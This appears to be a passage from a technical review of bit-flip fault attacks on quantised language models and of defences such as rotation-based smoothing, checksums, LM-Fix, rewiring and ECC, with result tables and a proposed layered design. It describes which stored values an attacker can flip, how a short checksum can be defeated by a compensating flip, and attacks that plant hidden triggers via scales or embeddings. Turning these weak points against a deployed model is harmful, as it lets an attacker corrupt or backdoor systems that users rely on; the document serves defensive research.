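RoR has a setting, β, that matters much more in small models than in large ones. The revised version compares each channel's peak with the outlier threshold τ. In a layer with 2^L channels, any channel with a peak above τ goes through all L mixing stages. A channel at or below βτ needs only the minimum number of stages:

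k_min = max(1, ⌊L/2⌋ − 1)

The brackets mean rounding down. Between the two limits, the number of stages rises with the logarithm of the peak, so a lower β mixes more channels deeply. RoR mixes channels in groups, so some channels go through more stages than they need.

In the Llama-2-7B layer with the verified fault, τ is about 2.4 and L is 12, so the minimum is five stages. At β = 0.30, a channel with a peak of 0.6 goes through at least five stages and contributes at most 0.11 to any rotated channel. At β = 0.15, it goes through at least seven and contributes at most 0.05.

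Liu and Chen tried three values of β on four models and ran a new progressive bit search for each combination. The table gives the perplexity after 30, 50, 75 and 100 flips.

| Model | Flips | β = 0.15 | β = 0.30 | β = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 30 | 42.4 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| | 50 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 95.2 |
| | 75 | 93.9 | 4,480 | 4,530 |
| | 100 | 139 | 5,070 | 4,990 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 30 | 11.1 | 96.8 | 136 |
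| | 50 | 11.1 | 1,350 | 2,580 |
| | 75 | 11.1 | 55,300 | 231,000 |
| | 100 | 33.0 | 3.4 million | 28.9 million |
| Llama-2-7B | 30 | 5.21 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| | 50 | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.21 |
| | 75 | 5.28 | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| | 100 | 5.34 | 5.31 | 5.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 6.19 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| | 50 | 6.32 | 6.35 | 6.44 |
| | 75 | 6.56 | 6.57 | 6.87 |
| | 100 | 7.71 | 6.84 | 9.14 |

SmolLM2-360M remained usable with β at 0.15 but not at 0.30, where its perplexity was 1,350 after 50 flips. With QuaRot-Had, the same model's perplexity passed 100 after 43 flips. RoR's advantage over ordinary rotation on this model therefore depends on β. The two 7B models survived 100 flips at every β tested.

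One possible reason is that the minimum amount of mixing is smaller in narrow layers. In OPT-125M's layers with 768 inputs, the largest group has 512 channels, so the minimum is three stages, which spread one channel's contribution over eight channels. In Llama-2-7B's layers with 4,096 inputs, the minimum is five stages, which spread it over 32. But limited mixing can't be the whole explanation, because QuaRot-Had mixes every channel fully and still failed early on the small models.

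Liu and Chen used these results to choose β = 0.15 for models below one billion parameters and 0.30 for the rest. The main results for these four models therefore use settings chosen with the same attack and benchmark, which probably makes those results look somewhat better than they should. The other four models give a fairer check. With β set by this rule, Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood nearly 100 flips, and the three larger models stayed below a perplexity of 100 throughout. A developer with a different small model should still run a new search for β, because the effects of a poor choice can be severe.

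In the same study, Liu and Chen tested whether it matters which channels get the deep mixing by keeping the amount of mixing the same but assigning the channels at random. RoR's ranking gave a lower perplexity after 100 flips than random assignment in all twelve combinations of model and β. For Llama-2-7B at β = 0.30, perplexity was 5.31 with the ranking and 181,000 with random assignment.

A random assignment can leave the worst outlier with only the minimum mixing, which in Llama-2-7B reduces its peak by a factor of 5.7 instead of 64. So a rotation that mixes some channels less than others must be designed around where the outliers are. The separate comparison with QuaRot-Had tests whether selective mixing beats full mixing, and RoR came out ahead only on the three models below one billion parameters.

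### Are larger models safer?

A larger model has more spare capacity, but it also has more bits that can flip. At the same bit error rate, unprotected Qwen2.5-7B received 18 times as many flips as Qwen2.5-0.5B and failed 17 times as often, so both models had about two failures per billion flips. OPT-125M had roughly 250 failures per billion flips, and Llama-2-7B had 0.06. Some of these rates are rough because they rest on one or two failures, but they suggest that a model's family matters at least as much as its size.

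Larger models aren't clearly more resistant to targeted attacks either. *SBFA* tested four Qwen3 models and counted the single bit flips that each pushed accuracy below the level of random guessing. The search tried only 100 candidates per model, so the counts are not totals.

| BF16 model | Damaging flips found, MMLU | Damaging flips found, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 15 |
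| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 37 |

When the attack could flip bits only in INT8 weights, the search found two flips that damaged performance on MMLU in each of the four models. On one NVIDIA A100 GPU, the search took about 12 minutes for Qwen3-1.7B and 18 minutes for the much larger Qwen3-14B.

Yan and colleagues found smaller models more fragile in their tests on .gguf files. Subramanian and colleagues got a mixed result when they zeroed two super weights in each of two OLMo models. Accuracy on science questions fell from 60.6 to 27.0 per cent in the 1B model, but only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent in the 7B model. However, perplexity rose more in the 7B model, about 4,400-fold compared with 3,700-fold. The larger model still answered most of the four-choice questions correctly, but it could no longer predict text usefully.

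Rotation should work better in larger models because their layers are wider. Full mixing reduces a single outlier by a factor of 28 in a layer with 768 channels and by a factor of 64 in one with 4,096. The targeted tests fit this pattern, since QuaRot-Had failed only on the three smallest models.

### Models trained to tolerate faults

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) report in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* that resilience can grow with size if a model trains with faults from the start. They trained thousands of Llama-style models with 7.9 million to 930 million parameters. Their work supports a proposed chip that would save energy by running at low voltage, detect its own arithmetic errors and discard the affected products.

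To simulate this, the researchers divided one input of each main matrix multiplication into blocks of four numbers and set each block to zero with probability p. They tried values of p up to 0.2, drew a new random pattern for every text, and did not inject faults into operations such as normalisation.

They measured the cost of the faults by comparing each model with a conventional one. If a faulty model with N parameters predicts text as well as a fault-free model with η parameters, its useful capacity is η/N. A model with a billion parameters that only matched a fault-free model of 600 million would have a capacity of 0.6. The fitted curve for unlimited training data is

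ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where n is the logarithm of N divided by 40 million, and the three constants depend on p. The squared term comes from the way these models improve with size. Compared with conventional models, they improve more slowly at first, but the improvement speeds up as they grow. Capacity therefore falls to a minimum at n = c₁/(2c₂) and then recovers.

McCourt and colleagues compare this recovery to efficient error-correcting codes, whose redundancy stays a fixed fraction of the whole as the system grows. They conjecture that models with 100 billion parameters might keep a useful share of their capacity. They can't confirm this from the formula, because its squared term would eventually give a faulty model more capacity than a perfect one. The true curve must therefore bend, and they accept that it could level off or fall to zero.

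The fit is also less certain for the largest models. The researchers trained the smaller models on up to 320 tokens per parameter, but those above 110 million parameters on no more than 20, so their estimate of the largest models' capacity with unlimited data is partly an extrapolation. They propose extending the experiment to models with about 100 billion parameters, which would take about 100 million GPU-hours, compared with 40,000 for this one.

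These faults are much milder than an attack on stored weights. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so the error in the output is no larger than that weight's normal contribution. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight of 0.02 that shares its scale with a weight of 1.0 causes an error about 50 times as large. The simulated faults were also random and changed with every text, while an attacker chooses which bit to flip and the flip remains in place. The study is good evidence that training can make a model less dependent on particular weights, but it doesn't show that a larger model would survive a deliberate flip.

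Models trained without faults did badly even under this mild test. The researchers trained one 50-million-parameter design on different amounts of text, and at high enough fault rates, the models trained on more text performed worse. McCourt and colleagues suggest that super weights may be responsible. If so, training small models for longer may make them more vulnerable to faults. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one they had trained with, although they needed more text to reach the same quality.

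The trained models are public, so other researchers could measure their outliers and flip their stored bits. That would directly test whether models with smoother activations tolerate faults better.

### Calibration and later changes

RoR uses sample text to find the outlier channels, so the channels it selects could become outdated. Liu and Chen used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from the training part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on the test part, which contains the same kind of writing. Accuracy also held up on the three multiple-choice tests, which used other text, but none of the tests involved long conversations or computer code.

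If RoR missed an outlier, some protection would remain. With only the minimum mixing, Llama-2-7B's outlier of 9.44 would contribute about 1.7 to each of 32 channels, compared with 0.15 after full mixing. A full Hadamard rotation needs no sample text and avoids the risk of missing an outlier.

Different passages of the same kind seem to produce similar outliers. Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights in OLMo-1B that caused the largest activation spikes in every WikiText-2 passage, and another 49 that did so only in some. The list of weights stabilised after about 100 passages, which suggests that Liu and Chen's 128 passages were enough for text of this kind.

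Fine-tuning a model after calibration could also move its outliers. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to chosen weight matrices, and the average size of the super weights changed by only 0.03 per cent. But they applied LoRA to the attention matrices, and most super weights are in the down-projection, so the training could hardly have changed them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how full fine-tuning would affect super weights.

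Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from models that developers had trained further to work with images. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits that AttentionBreaker chose cut accuracy by at least half when flipped, as did 62 or 63 in each of three image models built on it. Progressive bit search found three such bits in Gemma-2-2B and five or six in the image models built on it. The weak points mostly survived the extra training, so the channels behind them may have survived too. The safest order is still to fine-tune first, then calibrate, rotate and convert the weights to INT8.

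Liu and Chen tested RoR only on text. They warn that images may produce different activations and that a model that processes both text and images might need separate calibration for each. Xie and colleagues tested robot-control models that process images, but the rotation they used needed no calibration and the faults were in calculations. Until someone tests RoR on a model that processes images, a full Hadamard rotation is the more cautious choice for such models.

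## Which faults does smoothing leave uncovered?

Liu and Chen's tests flipped bits only in the INT8 weights of linear layers. A model also uses many other stored numbers, and one of these can affect far more of the calculation than any one weight. The table shows how many of these other numbers Qwen2.5-7B has, based on its published dimensions.

| Stored numbers | How many | What one wrong number changes |
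|---|---|---|
| INT8 weights inside the blocks | 6.5 billion | One product in one output |
| Quantisation scales | 1.4 million | All the weights that feed one output |
| Normalisation parameters | 204,000 | One channel, in every matrix that reads it |
| Attention biases | 129,000 | One output, by a fixed amount |
| Embedding table | 545 million | One feature of one token |
| Output matrix | 545 million | The score of one token |
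| RoR's own data | 3.4 million | One or more channels in one layer |

The random-fault trials on this model apparently left out the output matrix as well, although that matrix, which scores each possible next token, is a linear layer too. Each trial flipped about 15.66 million bits, which matches the weights inside the blocks alone.

### One bad scale

The software multiplies a whole sum of stored integers by one scale:

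y = s(x₁q₁ + x₂q₂ + … + x_d q_d)

If a fault multiplies s by r, the output becomes ry, so the error is

Δy = (r − 1)y

Smoothing does not prevent the error caused by a flip in an exponent bit of a quantization scale, which multiplies both the scale and the layer's output by a power of two. Rotation changes the activations and the quantized integers but leaves the layer's correct output almost unchanged, so the error is almost unchanged as well. Clipping the weights makes the scale smaller, but the flip still multiplies it by a power of two.

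Liu and Chen's models store scales as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit of a scale of 0.00787 changes it to 2.7 × 10³⁶. Qwen2.5-7B has about 1.4 million scales, and such a flip in almost any of them would probably ruin the model. The random-fault trials implied that only about 110 bits in its INT8 weights would do the same if flipped.

If those trials had included the scales, about 400 of these top exponent bits would have flipped in each trial, and every trial would probably have failed, with or without rotation. The absence of failures in the rotated models therefore depends on leaving the scales out.

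*Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the scales in quantised vision transformers, which are image models built much like language models. The attack made a model misclassify images that contained a hidden trigger. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with 50 flips, and Wang and colleagues report that it needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier attack. They tested it on five vision transformers, so the reduction may be different for language models.

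A range check works well on scales because a layer's scales are usually similar. If they all lie between 0.001 and 0.004, a check on that range limits the error in a scale to a factor of four. Rotation can narrow the range by making the largest weights of different outputs more alike.

### Normalisation parameters and biases

Rotating before RMSNorm multiplies by its learned numbers generally gives a different result from rotating after. Suppose two channels have activations of 4 and 0 and learned numbers of 1 and 3. Multiplying first and then rotating by 45 degrees gives 2.8 and 2.8. Rotating first and then multiplying gives 2.8 and 8.5. The two orders agree for every input only if all the mixed channels have the same learned number.

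RoR therefore rotates after normalisation and leaves the learned numbers unchanged. If a fault makes one of them a thousand times larger, its channel grows by the same factor for every token. Rotation spreads the enlarged channel out, but the rotated weights add the pieces back together, and the full error reaches the output.

The official .gguf files for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 store these parameters as 32-bit numbers, at higher precision than the weights. Abumandour and colleagues found that bit flips in such high-precision values harmed four quantised language models more than flips in the quantised weights did. In six image and audio networks, the expected squared error in the output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical bias as for one in a typical group of INT8 weights.

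Flips in high-precision values also spread further than flips in quantised weights. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the median flip in a high-precision value changed 54 per cent of the activations by more than a tenth and cut accuracy by 75 percentage points. The median flip in a quantised weight changed 1 per cent of them by that much and did not affect accuracy. Random faults rarely hit the high-precision values because there are so few of them, but their small number also helps a deliberate attacker, who has fewer places to search.

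Merging a normalisation layer's learned scales into the next layer's weights, as merged rotations require, also removes those scales as a target for bit flips. This isn't always possible. Gemma 2, for example, also normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward block just before adding it to the residual stream, so no single next matrix can absorb those scales.

### Embeddings and the defence's own data

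The embedding table turns each token into a row of numbers. A fault in one row matters only when that token appears, so a test on ordinary text can miss a fault in a rare token's row. That makes embeddings suitable for a hidden trigger. Liu and Chen mention two defences from earlier research: replacing the embeddings of rare tokens and randomising the table's layout in memory.

RoR adds data that is itself vulnerable to bit flips. For each input channel of each protected layer, it stores the channel's new position, its mixing depth and a sign. This takes six bytes per channel, or about 6.8 megabytes for Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong position could send an activation to the wrong weights. If the software multiplies by the stored sign directly, a top-bit flip turns a sign of 1 into −127, which would enlarge one rotated channel for every output. Liu and Chen don't claim that RoR withstands faults in this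 data. A full Hadamard rotation needs only the signs, so it has less data to protect.

### Routers and serving code

A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward part into many smaller networks, called experts. A small matrix called the router scores the experts for each token, and the model uses only the few with the highest scores. Lin and colleagues found that a few experts are closely tied to the token that ends a response. They corrupted the router so that it avoided those experts, which made some outputs up to 87 times as long.

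Smoothing is poorly suited to router faults. It prevents very large errors, but a small error can change which experts the router picks if their scores are close. A separate integrity check would take little computation. In Mixtral-8x7B, for example, the routers hold only about a million of the model's 46.7 billion parameters. A limit on response length would also cap the computation a successful attack could waste.

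A fault can disrupt a model without changing any of its stored numbers. Many services compile the model's operations in advance, and a program on the host computer's processor decides which compiled version to run and sends the work to the GPU. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that one flipped bit in this program could make the model produce nonsense or slow the service. In end-to-end tests on four language models, some faults made responses about 97 to 125 times slower without changing the text.

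Both effects got past FaR and LM-Fix. A check on the model's output can't detect a slowdown that leaves the output correct, so an operator would have to monitor response times as well.

### Checksums

In Liu and Chen's current version, RADAR's checksum is a two-bit signature for each group of 512 weights. The software recalculates the signatures while the model runs and suppresses any group whose signature has changed, without restoring the original weights.

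Suppressing the groups of weights that contain faults works best when faults are rare. Ten scattered flips in a 7B model would suppress at most 5,120 weights, less than one in a million. But if one of those groups contained a super weight, suppressing it could break the model.

RADAR failed all of Liu and Chen's random-fault trials, but those trials are poorly suited to it. At their bit error rate, a group of 512 weights has 1.2 flips on average. Even if RADAR reacted only to top-bit flips, it would suppress about one group in seven throughout the model. Liu and Chen acknowledge that this result does not measure RADAR's general ability to detect faults.

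The scheme's main security weakness is its two-bit signature, which has only four possible values, so many different changes leave it the same. An attacker who knows the scheme can make a second change that hides the first. A longer signature with a secret key would make this much harder but would need more storage and computation.

The current version also corrects the first version's overstated storage figure for RADAR. The next table gives the new overheads for Qwen2.5-7B on an H200.

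| Defence | Extra storage | Extra time on prompts | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.049% | 4.4% | 123% |
| FaR | 1.4% | 434% | 118% |
| RoR | 0.104% | 6.1% | 4.8% |

RADAR slows text generation because it rechecks every weight for each new token. A full check takes about 1.2 times as long as generating one token, so checking once per 200-token response would add only about 0.6 per cent to the generation time, but the model would run unchecked in between. Liu and Chen warn that these timings do not reproduce the original ones, which came from a simulated Arm processor running image classifiers.

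### LM-Fix

LM-Fix tests a model by running a fixed text through it, generating one token and comparing the last layer's output with the output stored from the undamaged model. It treats any difference as a fault. By default, it runs this test after the model generates each response but before the user receives it.

If the outputs differ, the repair has four stages:

1. Clear the cache and repeat the test, in case the stored weights are intact.
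2. Compare each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer.
3. Find which columns of its weight matrix give wrong results, then turn the matrix on its side and do the same for the rows. The damaged weights lie where the two sets cross.
4. Solve a set of linear equations for the original weights. The software treats the stored bits as integers here, so rounding can't spoil the answer.

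Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Detected, 1-token test | Detected, 200-token test | Detected, 1,000-token test | Extra time, 200-token test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, INT8 | 34.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, FP8 | 8.1% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BF16 | 18.9% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% |
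| Qwen2-7B, BF16 | 14.2% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 3.4% |

The paper's summary claims a detection rate above 94 per cent, but with the 200-token test, the rate was below that for five of the ten models. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The timings assume responses of up to 200 tokens. The test takes just as long after a one-line answer, so the relative delay would be larger.

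LM-Fix needs less than a kilobyte of extra memory to detect faults. To repair them, it needs extra memory equal to 1.9 to 5 per cent of the model's size. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. It also caught and repaired every fault from two published attacks on Llama-3.2-3B, including the one by Coalson and colleagues, though neither attack was designed to evade it.

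The method can only detect a fault that changes the test result. A 200-token text uses at most 200 of Qwen2.5-7B's roughly 152,000 embedding rows, and in a mixture-of-experts model it may not activate every expert. An attacker who knew the text could look for faults that don't change the result, so operators should keep the text secret and change it regularly. Each new text needs a new reference from an undamaged copy of the model.

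### Rewiring

Forget and Rewire (FaR) does not check for faults, so it neither detects nor repairs them. Like rotation, it is meant to make each weight matter less.

Liu and Chen rewired only 0.05 per cent of the connections, to limit the loss of accuracy and speed. FaR had no failures in their random-fault trials, but targeted searches broke every model it protected within 46 flips. Its irregular connections are also a poor fit for GPUs, which helps explain the delays in the table. The original tests of FaR used much smaller models, and its designers acknowledged that it would need more optimisation for models with billions of parameters.

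### Error-correcting memory

ECC protects bits regardless of what they represent, so it covers scales, normalisation parameters and embeddings as well as weights. On the host computer, it can also protect the serving program.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory can still fail when several bits flip in one block. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite ECCploit, an earlier attack that got past ECC, and a field study of DDR4 memory that found many faults too large for ordinary ECC to correct. They recommend Chipkill, a stronger scheme that can recover data even if a whole memory chip fails.

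In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that protecting all of a 7B INT8 model with one check byte for every eight bytes of data would take about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory, plus time for verification. They therefore tested whether protecting a small part of a model would be enough.

### Why the search must start again

Gao and colleagues studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They made part of a model immune to flips, then searched for new damaging bits in the rest. They counted a model as broken when the average error in its movements exceeded 0.5, on a scale where a normal action is about 0.8.

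| Protected part | Share of weights | Flips needed to break the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3 |
| Action head | 2.3% | 3 |
| Action head and one early layer | 5.3% | 100 |
| First six layers | 20.6% | 100 |

Protecting only the action head, which produces the final movements, did not help, because the new search found equally damaging bits in an early layer. Replaying the old flips could have hidden this failure, since any in the protected head would no longer have worked.

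In simulated tasks, protecting the early layer (3.1 per cent of the weights) kept the robot working in 24 of 30 trials after 3 flips and in 18 of 30 after 100. Without protection, it failed all 30 after 3 flips. With a random 3 per cent of the weights protected, it succeeded in only 3. The approach did not work on π₀, a robot model that builds each movement in several steps. Protecting 14 per cent of the part that generates movements failed because the damage moved elsewhere.

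Liu and Chen did search again after rotation, but only among the INT8 weights. Gao and colleagues also assumed that the scales were safe. An attacker who can reach any part of memory has no reason to target only the weights, and a strong defence for the weights makes the scales a more attractive target.

### A layered design for an INT8 model

None of the studies discussed here tested smoothing together with separate protection for scales and normalisation parameters, so the following design for Qwen2.5-7B is based on reasoning and has not been tested.

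1. Turn on ECC in the GPU and the host computer.
2. Merge the normalisation parameters into the next weights, then rotate the weights and convert them to INT8. Treat the output matrix the same way.
3. Keep three copies of the scales, the attention biases and the rotation's data. Whenever the software reads them, use the value that at least two copies share for each bit.
4. Store a checksum for each embedding row and check it when a text uses that token.
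5. Run a full checksum or an LM-Fix test at regular intervals, and reload damaged parts from a clean copy.
6. Limit response length and raise an alarm if generation becomes unusually slow.

With RoR, the two extra copies of the scales in step 3 would take about 25 megabytes, or 0.4 per cent of the model's size. If one bit in 20,000 flipped at random, roughly the rate on the worst card in *GPUThor* with ECC off, about 70 of the scales' top exponent bits would flip in a single copy. A vote among three copies would reduce the expected number of wrong top bits to about 0.01. An attacker who could choose the bits would need to flip the same bit in only two copies, so the copies should be in separate areas of memory.

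The software should also compare the copies of the scales each time it reads them, because scales affect every token. This adds only about 0.4 per cent to the data it reads per token, but the delay could be larger, as it was with RoR. Verifying embedding checksums takes less work, because each token needs only one row.

Some of these measures could work better together. If RADAR suppressed a group containing a super weight, the model might collapse. Full rotation over 4,096 channels would spread that super weight's contribution, leaving only about an eighth of it in a group of 512 weights from the same output, so losing the group should do less harm.

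A proper test would let the search for damaging flips target any stored bit, including those in the copies and checksums, and would repeat the search after every change to the defence. The number of flips the whole system withstands would depend on its weakest part, even if the rotated weights alone could survive many more.
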